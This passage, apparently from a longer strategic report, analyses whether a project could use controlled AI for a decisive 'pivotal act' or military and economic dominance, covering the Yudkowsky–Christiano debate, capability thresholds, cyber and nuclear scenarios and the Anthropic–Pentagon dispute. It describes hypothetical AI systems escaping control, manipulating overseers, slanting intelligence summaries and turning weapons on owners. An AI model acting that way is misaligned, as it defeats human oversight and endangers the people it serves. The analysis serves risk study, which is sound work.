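A project could also let its AI carry out one large task, such as disabling the computers that rivals use for AI training, and then switch the AI off. This could be much faster than building weapons from an oracle's designs, and the AI would have whatever access it needed for weeks instead of years.

Such a system is a genie in Bostrom's sense. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during the task, and its builders can limit its abilities to what the task requires. The task also has an end, as long as the AI doesn't value doing it ever more thoroughly. If told to paint a car pink, it should paint one car and stop. Even so, the page suggests only that this might reduce the problem from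 "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

In the discussion below the page, Christiano objects that a genie needs people for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He would prefer an AI that predicts what its users would say and consults them only occasionally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that predicting people that well is probably much harder than doing a limited task cautiously. Christiano's objection is weaker for a single task than for a system in daily use, because a project's staff can answer several hundred questions once. Under his alternative, people would also lose close control of the AI, which would mostly approve its own steps on their behalf.

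Yudkowsky calls the kind of task he has in mind a *pivotal act*. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the original definition from Arbital, which covers only actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice the term usually refers to one large action, done with powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky wants such an act to prevent a catastrophe, not to put a project in power. But a project that stopped everyone else from building advanced AI would be the only one with it, so his reasons for pessimism also apply to a project that wants to dominate its rivals.

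### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act would work

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that building AI with general abilities like people's will kill everyone. He first argues that a careful project can't prevent this just by building an AI too weak to be dangerous, because a less careful company can still build a destructive one six months later. The careful project therefore has to use its AI to stop the others while few of them are close behind.

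His usual example of a sufficient act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most advanced AI. He imagines tiny machines, designed by an AI, that find and destroy the chips worldwide. He doesn't recommend this, partly because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to control. He expects every act that would work to be politically unacceptable, so he chose an example he could disown.

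He calls the example a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. If it weren't an overestimate, he reasons, destroying the chips would be the least demanding act that works, and he would have to defend it. He uses the example to test other people's proposals for keeping AI safe. Many sound good for a weak system but, he finds, wouldn't work on one that could shut down every such chip in the world.

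Yudkowsky then argues that no easier act would be enough, or in his words, that "there are no pivotal weak acts." If people could stop all the other projects with the abilities they already have, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. They can't, because the other developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as they are. The AI would therefore have to do something that people couldn't work out for themselves, and an AI that can do that isn't weak enough for its weakness to make it safe.

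A project might hope to train an AI that has only the skill the project needs. Yudkowsky thinks the AI's abilities would extend beyond the approved task, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. An AI that could design machines to destroy chips could presumably design machines to kill people. He compares running such an AI to running a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its operators maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

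Even a weak AI could do things people haven't already done, because it can supply so much work. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of Yudkowsky's list, observes that AI models can read a program's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases while their user sleeps, which is work the user could understand but wouldn't have bothered to do. Ten thousand copies of an AI no cleverer than a good human specialist might find enough flaws in a rival's computers to disable them. Such a project would need less intelligence but a broader range of work, so the people overseeing it would either have to approve far more steps or have a strong reason to stop approving them.

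Yudkowsky also seems to have a company in mind. A great power can already sabotage or bomb a data centre without AI, so it would need AI only for the parts of the task that its own forces can't do.

### Two thresholds

Like the earlier question of how much autonomy to grant, Yudkowsky's claim depends on which of two thresholds comes first, but here they are levels of capability. Let *U* be the level at which an AI becomes useful enough to carry out a decisive task, and *D* the level at which it becomes so dangerous that close control fails. The project needs an AI whose capability *C* lies between them:

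*U* ≤ *C* < *D*

Such an AI can exist only if *U* is below *D*.

Yudkowsky assumes that *U* is high because the task requires new technology and has to succeed against capable opponents. He assumes that *D* is low. He thinks an AI much cleverer than people could probably escape their control even if they only read its outputs, because it could use those outputs to manipulate them.

Bensinger (2023) argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that hard scientific work requires a system to plan which thoughts to pursue and ignore the rest. Bensinger doubts that developers could build a system that is this strategic about its own reasoning without also making it strategic about the outside world.

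Neither *U* nor *D* is a fixed property of the AI. Both depend partly on what the project and its rivals do.

| Change | Effect on *U* | Effect on *D* |
|---|---|---|
| The project's armed forces do part of the task | Falls | Little change |
| The project chooses a less ambitious task | Falls | Little change |
| Rivals hide or guard their data centres better | Rises | Little change |
| The project improves its monitoring | Little change | Rises |
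| Reviewers have to approve steps too quickly to understand them | Little change | Falls |

Gradual progress in AI doesn't guarantee that a safe and useful system will exist. If *D* is lower than *U*, slow progress means that the project spends longer with an AI that is dangerous but not yet decisive. If *U* is lower, slow progress makes it more likely that a model will fall between the two. Suppose *U* is 60 and *D* is 70 on some scale of capability. If each new model is 25 points better than the last, there is a 40% chance that one will fall in that range, whereas with steps of 5 points, two will.

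Yudkowsky points out that nobody in his community has managed to name a weak act that would work. This is evidence that *U* is above *D*, but its strength depends on whether someone who thought of such an act would announce it. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that one exists. If people would have found and published an existing act 60% of the time, their silence lowers that chance to 29%, but only to 44% if they would have done so 20% of the time.

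There are good reasons to keep such an idea private, since carrying it out would probably be illegal and would work better if the targets didn't expect it. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, guesses that most people who think a pivotal act is necessary are unwilling to discuss their thoughts. The people who searched before 2022 also had to guess what AI would be good at, and a task that looked impossible for a safe system then might be possible now.

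### Whether AI becomes decisive before it becomes dangerous

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to make the world much safer but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. He isn't sure people will be able to use this sweet spot, especially for long. A project could stay in it by refusing to upgrade its AI, but its rivals would continue to improve theirs. Some researchers aim to widen the range with safeguards designed on the assumption that the AI is hostile.

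The best-known reply to Yudkowsky is Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano expects AI to speed up research, including research on AI safety, well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He also expects developers to train AI on small tasks that give quick feedback, then combine the resulting abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. If he is right, a project could accomplish something very difficult without any one system inventing the whole plan, and people could inspect the pieces as the work proceeded.

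*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* finds that events have favoured Christiano's description. Companies train their models on huge numbers of short tasks, and the first major gains in science and engineering have come from people working closely with AI. This is evidence that there is a band in which AI is useful. It is less clear that the band extends to decisive actions, because helping a scientist is much easier than disarming a country.

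Christiano thinks people could check an AI's proposals for a pivotal act, since checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. But a commenter on the 2026 review suggests that people might need months or years to understand a design for chip-destroying machines. They would have to establish that the machines attack only chips, and not people or the AI's off switch. The interceptor poses the same problem, but its engineers can test it on a dummy warhead before relying on it, whereas a project can't rehearse destroying every chip in the world.

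Even Christiano doesn't expect the band to last long. He thinks people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm somewhere. He also expects less than a year to pass between AI being able to seize power with robot weapons already under its control and being able to do so from a role in research alone. Refusing to give an AI weapons would then give a project some extra months, which may be enough for one quick operation but not for a long construction programme.

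The 2026 review rejects Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars because a skill such as programming improves much faster than others when companies spend more on training it. In the comments, a critic replies that such training can push one skill only slightly ahead of the rest, and that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. Another commenter was struck by how little recent training on reasoning carried over to other tasks. OpenAI's models became very good at both mathematics and hacking in 2026, but this doesn't show whether training one skill improves others, because developers train models heavily on both mathematics and programming.

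For a project planning a single action, the most important question is whether the skill it needs would also help the AI escape control. An AI that can break into a rival's data centre can probably break into its developer's monitoring system, while one that is brilliant at designing rocket engines might not be able to. *Bounded AI might be viable* defends the band on these grounds, proposing systems with "spiked" abilities, high in some areas and low in others. People would also be able to interrupt the system, as a second layer of protection.

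The second layer relies on people noticing harmful effects before they become unacceptable. This is a reasonable assumption for a factory that takes a year to build, but not for an attack that is over in an hour. The tasks that are easiest to separate from dangerous skills are mostly slow, while the quick operations that best suit a genie tend to involve hacking or other skills it could also use against its owners.

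Christiano also thinks the search for one decisive act is misguided. In his view, AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up the easy opportunities for growth that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit. Yudkowsky considers these far too weak, because none of them stops the next company from building a dangerous AI. They would also do little for a project that wants power, since better safety research protects everyone who reads it, including the project's rivals.

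Christiano also objects that a company able to restrict the world's powerful computers by force could use the same force to dictate a new world order, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over in secret and how strongly governments would respond. If Christiano is right, *U* is higher than it looks, because the AI must be able to protect the project from retaliation as well as carry out the act. A government with its own armed forces would already have some of that protection.

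### Sharing the change among many institutions

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody can make a change this large with an AI that is safe merely because it is weak. He takes this as a reason not to let one company or one AI make the change. He distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a much safer world, from a pivotal act, in which one institution brings about that outcome alone. In a *pivotal process*, several states and companies would each contribute to the outcome.

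His example is an "AI immune system". The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that damage electronics) to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some institutions designed the devices and others installed them in their own countries.

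Critch thinks a process would be safer because it changes the world piece by piece. A company known to be planning to destroy everyone else's chips would frighten its competitors into racing harder. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. A chief executive might reasonably worry that such employees would one day act on their own ideas about the greater good, copy the AI onto a thumb drive and use it against the company.

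Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how alarming such plans are. Another commenter compared the pulse devices to missiles and asked whether one would fire into China or Russia if the system flagged a suspected rogue AI there.

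Yudkowsky is right that somebody would have to use force against those who refuse, but it matters who can order it. If five governments each have to agree before a device fires, none of them can use the network to rule the other four. Governments have worked together on large changes before, as when they eradicated smallpox through the World Health Organization in the 1960s and 1970s. That was easier because a country gained nothing by letting smallpox spread at home, whereas a country that kept building AI after the others stopped could gain a great deal.

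The immune system would need considerable autonomy. People couldn't inspect the activity of every computer, so software would have to decide what looked like a rogue AI. If a rogue AI could copy itself within seconds, waiting for five governments to approve a pulse would take too long, so the system would have to use its weapons independently all over the world. A commenter also argues that software complex enough to recognise rogue AI would be complex enough to hack, which would make it an obvious target for the AI it was supposed to stop.

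A pivotal process would not give any one project a decisive strategic advantage, though it might satisfy a government that wants safety more than power.

### Stopping rivals once and ruling them afterwards

Even a successful act may not stop rivals for long. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling every year, and an AI destroys all of it but leaves the factories standing. The factories must have made half of that stock in the past year, so they could replace all of it in two years without expanding.

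The project could destroy or occupy the factories too. The most advanced chips come from a small number of very large plants, which human inspectors could watch without help from AI. But rivals would still have their knowledge, and better software would let them use less hardware. If the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI halved every year, after five years a rival would need only about 3% of the original number. The inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller sites, and eventually the project would probably want AI to search them.

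A delay can be enough if the project has a plan for using the time. One reply to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* points out that six years would be plenty for someone whose second plan works within that time. Bensinger wants a pause long enough for researchers to work out how to give an AI human values. A project that wants to stay dominant has a harder problem, because it needs its rivals to remain weak indefinitely.

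Pressure to build the next AI can also come from inside the winning project. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time due to Internal Time Pressure* argues that removing every outside competitor might not gain much time. For example, the project's leaders might be old and hope that a stronger AI could extend their lives, or two factions might each fear that the other would build the stronger AI first.

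The project could keep its genie and use it again whenever a rival began to recover, but each use would carry some risk of losing control. If that risk were 2% per use, and independent each time, monthly use would bring the total risk to about 22% after one year and 91% after ten. Experience might make later uses safer, unless the AI was only waiting for a better opportunity to seize control.

Repeated use would also affect the people giving the orders. Arbital warns that a genie poses a moral hazard to its users for as long as they use it, because they can always ask for something else. A project that intended only to stop its rivals from building AI might next order the genie to stop them from rearming, and then to remove a government that objected.

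Ruling people involves far more than preventing them from doing one thing. The project would have to decide what its rivals could produce, respond to protests and keep their officials obedient. If it gave the genie a separate command for each of these jobs, people would have to make a constant stream of decisions, which Christiano thinks would soon become impractical. The project could instead give the genie a single command to keep the rivals under control, but that task would have no end, so the genie would have become a sovereign.

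Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that even well-behaved AI could reliably protect the world from hostile AI by ordinary means such as better cybersecurity. He thinks lasting protection may require extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating hostile AI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AI that people cannot correct. The last option would give up close control by design. People could in principle enforce a worldwide ban themselves, but they would need inspectors and soldiers in every country that could build the necessary chips, for as long as the ban lasted.

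## Cyber operations and military force

A government that wanted to disarm its rivals would probably use its AI in its existing armed forces. Military decisions are made at different levels, depending on how long they can wait. A cabinet may spend weeks deciding whether to go to war, and a headquarters plans a day or two ahead. But a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so the crew can switch it to automatic and let it choose its own targets. An AI could work at any of these levels, but would need much more autonomy at some than at others.

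### Intelligence and planning

An AI can analyse far more intercepted messages and satellite pictures than human analysts can, and it can simulate thousands of versions of a campaign before it begins. This work requires access to secrets but not to weapons. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

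People can make every decision to act themselves, and waiting for them usually does little harm. An analyst who takes an hour to check a report delays a campaign by an hour at most. The delay matters more when the target can move, because a missile launcher that a satellite photographed at noon may be somewhere else by one o'clock.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects people to keep making strategic decisions too, because governments already have groups of experts to make them, the departments involved want different things, and an opponent might manipulate an AI. But Lohn suggests that leaders could ask an AI how the other side would respond to a move before making it, which might prevent wars that start through miscalculation. Lohn also warns that leaders who trusted these predictions might go right up to the point where they expected retaliation,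 which could be treacherous.

An AI in this role that turned on its owner would command no forces, but it would know the owner's secrets and influence what commanders believed about the enemy. For example, it could leave one important report out of a summary of ten thousand. It would also be a tempting target for spies because, as Lohn notes, a model that has absorbed a large amount of classified reporting is far easier to steal than the separate reports.

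Intelligence is also of limited use without forces that can act on it. Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the Allied troops on Crete in May 1941, knew from decoded messages when and roughly where German paratroopers would land, but he still lost the island in under two weeks.

### Cyber operations

Attackers have stronger reasons to delegate in cyber operations. Lohn mentions speed and the difficulty of managing many agents individually. An agent may also be out of contact with its owner, because it works inside the enemy's network, where too many messages to and from the outside could give it away. Some of the best-protected networks have no outside connection at all.

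Lack of contact is the most serious obstacle to close control, because it makes approval impossible rather than slow. An officer can decide whether to send an agent into a sealed network but can't approve what it does there. Instructions fixed in advance may still be enough. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, followed such instructions to damage centrifuges at a sealed Iranian nuclear plant. Its makers could write them because they knew the plant in great detail. An attacker who knew less would need software that could work out what to do on its own.

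Speed is a weaker reason to give AI autonomy in cyber operations than it seems. Lohn points out that copying files and encrypting disks already happen about as fast as the hardware allows. AI can do more to speed up slow jobs such as finding flaws in software, and attackers can do much of that on their own systems under human supervision. Cyber operations have often taken a lot of preparation, so people have time to approve the plan, though perhaps not each step of the attack. An attacker who waits can still lose the opportunity, since the defender may fix the flaw first.

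Supervising a large number of AI agents is a staffing problem. Suppose a state attacks 2,000 networks at once and each attack requires ten decisions an hour. If an officer can make 20 sensible decisions an hour, the state needs 1,000 officers on duty. The American military's Cyber Mission Force has about 6,000 people, so a great power could just about staff this operation, but not one against 200,000 networks.

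Launching more attacks makes both success and mistakes more likely. If each attack has a 5% chance of achieving its purpose, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. If each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, there is almost a 10% chance that the 100 attempts will cause at least one. Lohn thinks the danger is greatest when attackers delegate to AI for speed or scale rather than because it is reliable. The mistakes could include damage to bystanders and accidental escalation. In 2017, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies that had nothing to do with the conflict.

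Even successful cyberattacks may not subdue a country. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. Lohn observes that cyberattacks have so far achieved fewer strategic objectives than other kinds of force. He also warns that AI could make countries more vulnerable if it replaces manual controls and people forget how to use them.

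If the agents turned on their owner, the harm they could do would depend partly on the computers they ran on. An agent hidden on an enemy's machine may have to run a small model, because a large one would use enough computing power to attract attention. Agents on remote servers would have fewer such limits. The enemy could also capture an agent and reuse it, or test it to find out when it would attack.

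Anthropic restricts who may use its models' most dangerous cyber abilities. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards covering cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, which suggests that a developer can make a strong capability useful without giving it to everyone.

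The restriction limits who may use the model, not what the model may do without human approval. An approved organisation could still let Mythos work unsupervised inside a sensitive network. And because both versions share one underlying model, someone who stole the weights could bypass the restriction.

Restricted access also gives Anthropic little power over rivals. It can decide who gets better tools first, and Lohn anticipated that such control could leave some customers with weaker defences than others. This gives Anthropic real influence, but far less than it would need to disarm a country.

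### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. People can still choose the place, the time and the kind of target. An army that lets a drone spend twenty minutes searching ten kilometres of front for tanks has given it a lot of independence, but only a narrow task and control over very few resources. If the army insists on approving each attack, it may lose the target, or even the drone if the enemy is jamming the radio link.

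The danger to the owner depends mainly on whether one AI commands many weapons. A single AI that directed ten thousand drones could use them against the owner. It would still depend on people to charge the batteries and load the ammunition, but it might win a short fight anyway. Ten thousand drones with separate, simple programs can't plan a coup. Even if a superintelligence wrote the programs, the owner would mostly have to worry about hidden instructions, as with the interceptor designed by an oracle.

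A state could therefore keep its most capable AI away from its weapons and accept that the weapons would work together less well. This choice would be harder to justify in a war against an enemy whose drones all acted on one plan. The case for unified command thus rests on competition, and its strength depends on how much advantage coordination gives.

Like the interceptor, a brilliant design for drone swarms would take a long time to reach the battlefield. The political scientist James Fearon adds that people would have to settle thousands of small disagreements between organisations to get it there. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon also guesses that better targeting would favour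 defenders, because an army has to expose itself when it crosses ground to take territory. If he is right, drones would help a project protect itself more than they would help it conquer others.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic disagreed over who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In January, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

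Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered its products removed within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

Two courts reached different results on related measures. In August, a federal judge in California found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's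 designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was two to one, and the case concerned a separate law on the security of government purchases.

Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) wrote that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

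Before the dispute, the armed forces had used Claude widely without breaching either limit, so they evidently got a lot of value from an AI that they could not use for autonomous killing. The demand for "any lawful use" shows that the Pentagon was prepared to give up a useful system rather than let a supplier restrict it, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon was about to field autonomous weapons. Even if a company keeps its promise to control its AI closely, a government can turn to a supplier with looser terms.

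### How war could loosen control

War may make officials more willing to take risks with AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers don't fight each other directly. They suggest that time pressure and scarce resources could lead officials to deploy an AI before it is safe, then to give it more information, more power to issue commands and more freedom to act without approval.

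A long war could also remove the people who would have supervised the AI. A government that has lost many administrators and officers may use AI to replace them in intelligence and coordination. Mistakes would then be harder to notice, and there might be nobody with both the authority and the physical access to shut down a system in a war zone.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and give reasons to doubt it. Commanders may become more cautious in war, because an unpredictable weapon could lose them a battle. Safety measures may not make AI slower or less capable. AI might strengthen a weak government by keeping better records and reducing corruption. Kempkey and colleagues also don't claim that smaller wars create more of this pressure than ordinary competition over AI does.

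Governments have loosened their control of weapons for similar reasons before. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval if an attack had cut them off from him. Fear of losing contact is also one of the reasons Lohn gives for delegating to AI. But Eisenhower gave this authority in peacetime, after long discussion, and only for emergencies. The precedent suggests that even careful governments delegate when they expect to be out of contact, but not that they will do so hastily.

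### Attacks on a nuclear deterrent

To dominate a nuclear power completely, a state would need a way to prevent it from retaliating. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons" first among five security problems that advanced AI might cause. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, some such weapons would give a state "subnuclear dominance", meaning it could subdue its adversaries in many ways but not stop their nuclear missiles. Others would give it a "strategic monopoly", for example by revealing the position of every submarine.

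Fearon doubts that AI will provide a strategic monopoly. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real enemy. The table shows the chance of destroying every weapon if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate for each weapon | 50 weapons | 200 weapons |
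|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, an attacker facing 200 weapons would have nearly a one in five chance of leaving at least one, which could destroy a city. With 50 weapons, that chance falls to about one in twenty, so a small arsenal offers less protection unless its owner hides it well. But real failures wouldn't be independent. If the attacker were wrong about how submarines behave, all of the submarines could survive, and without a test the attacker might never discover the mistake.

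Missile defence also struggles with missiles that change course at random, because their paths are hard to predict, and with decoys, which multiply the number of objects to track. A rival could avoid missile defence altogether by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country. Fearon thinks AI could defeat all these options only if it had something like mind control, such as the ability to brainwash or extort the people who run a rival's nuclear forces. An AI that could do this to guarded officers abroad could presumably do it to its owner's staff too.

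An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point reaches a similar conclusion about hiding and finding. AI may help a state detect faint traces of a submarine, but it can also direct underwater drones that imitate submarines, or insert false images into an enemy's satellite data. The article argues that a decisive lead in this contest might be brief and hard to recognise at the time. Since both works appeared in 2025, AI has become much better at finding software flaws, so deterrents that depend on secure computers may be less safe than Fearon expected. But his arguments about decoys, smuggling and the lack of a realistic test don't depend on how capable the attacker's AI is.

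If a project tried anyway, its leaders could keep the decision to attack, but they might have little time to make it. Suppose a rival has 50 mobile launchers and the AI can locate each one 95% of the time. If the gaps in tracking are independent, it can locate all 50 at once for less than two hours a day, probably in short stretches. By the time the president has been briefed, the AI may have lost track of a launcher again. The project would then be tempted to authorise the AI in advance to attack whenever it has located all 50.

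An AI with this authority would be extremely dangerous to its owner. It would command a large stock of accurate weapons and know in detail where the armed forces were. Threatening it with nuclear retaliation would be of little use, because it has no population to protect and its computers might be in the owner's cities.

A rival's nuclear arsenal may therefore make it harder for the project to dominate that rival without making it harder for the AI to take over the project. On the scale of autonomy used earlier, the arsenal would raise the score at which the project could dominate its rivals, but not the score at which the AI could seize power. If Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation will remain possible, a project could give its AI enough autonomy to lose control of it and still not completely dominate its rivals.

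The rival may loosen control of its own weapons in response, because automatic retaliation becomes more attractive the more a state fears a disarming attack. The United States and China have both committed to human control of nuclear decisions, according to the Modern War Institute. But Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic system designed to ensure retaliation if an attack cuts off its leaders, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

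### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent may act before it does. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war that would destroy both. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

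States have considered attacks of this kind before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so states can also choose to accept a rival's new weapon.

The threat of sabotage makes it harder to keep close control of the AI, because slow checks give rivals time to attack, and computers spread out to protect them from attack are harder to switch off. Promising to keep the AI under control wouldn't reassure rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that a rival has reason to fear the project whether or not it keeps control of its AI.

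Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to build data centres far from cities instead of hiding or scattering computers. They also want states to let others see what happens inside the data centres and to explain in advance how they would respond to a threat. Sabotage would then kill fewer people, and mistakes would be less likely. But a state that accepted these measures would be giving up its attempt at dominance, because its rivals could always stop it.

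Rivals might also misjudge how close a project was to superintelligence. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles. According to the Modern War Institute article, anything comparable is unlikely to reveal the first superintelligence. A rival might attack a project that posed no immediate danger, or wait until an attack could no longer succeed. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a false belief in a wonder weapon could start a war.

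### Dominance by threat

A project might try to rule by showing its power without using it. Lohn suggests that if AI made cyberattacks easy, attackers might hardly need to carry them out, because the threat alone could make defenders shut down services they couldn't protect. If threats were enough, the AI might never have to fight a war, and people would have plenty of time to decide what to demand.

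The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a good historical test of this idea. People controlled the weapon tightly. A civilian commission took custody of the bombs in 1947, and in July 1948 President Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces, even though the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. Each bomb also took a team of about 40 people roughly two days to assemble.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States only limited leverage. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis, but the blockade continued for another ten months and ended after an airlift had shown that the western powers could supply the city. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb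 in August 1949.

One reason was that the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. Truman was also plainly reluctant to use the bomb again, and Soviet leaders took care to look unimpressed.

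Looser control probably wouldn't have made much difference. If Truman had given the bombs to his generals, they would have had the same number of bombs and faced the same Soviet army. So although the monopoly is good evidence that a frightening weapon doesn't make other countries obey, it is weak evidence that close human control was the reason they didn't obey. The monopoly may have been more useful for discouraging a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked.

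Fearon notes that the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, yet has had no noticeable success in forcing it to give up its weapons programme. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The stronger side can lose if it cares less about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival usually cares more than one trying to extend its influence.

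An AI lead might make threats more believable because the project could do harm in small amounts, which Truman could not do with atomic bombs. For example, the project could close a port for a day without killing anyone, then threaten to close ten.

A cyberattack can lose its value once the rival has seen it. Closing one port would show the rival which flaws to fix in the others, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima did not make the next bomb less effective. The project would have to keep finding new ways in and might need to leave AI agents inside the rival's networks for years, ready to act if the rival refused a demand. During that time people could decide whether to attack, but the agents would already be on computers that the project couldn't switch off.

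## Economic dominance through mass deployment

A project could become dominant without threatening its rivals if its economy grew so much faster than theirs that they could no longer afford to compete. To grow that fast, it would have to use AI almost everywhere, in offices, factories, warehouses and power stations. This route to dominance requires broader deployment than any other, though each copy of the AI might have little independence and control few resources.

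Many capable AI agents together can rival a skilled workforce, so a country could add labour by buying chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore predicts that a country's economic power will depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips it has, whereas in the past it depended mainly on wealth and population.

### When an early lead keeps growing

Technological leads have usually shrunk as other countries copied the leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when a lead in AI would grow instead. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance.

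The model compares two economies by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Some versions also include ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead. Once that lead fades, the outcome depends on how the gaps between the two economies affect one another.

Let *q* be the gap in quality and *d* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale where 0 means the two economies are equal. If hardware is plentiful, then each year:

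change in *q* = *βd* − *aq*

change in *d* = *ρq* − *bd*

The rates *a* and *b* measure how fast each gap would close by itself as the follower copies the leader. Wide use improves the AI because developers learn from running it, and *β* is the strength of that effect. Better AI also attracts more use, with strength *ρ*. When *a* and *b* are both positive, the lead grows only if *βρ* is greater than *ab*.

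Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as quickly as before.

A shortage of chips or electricity slows the leader down by limiting how much AI it can run. But a richer country can buy more hardware, so the shortage may instead protect its lead. If using better AI to develop the next AI widens the gap faster than copying closes it, *a* becomes negative and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

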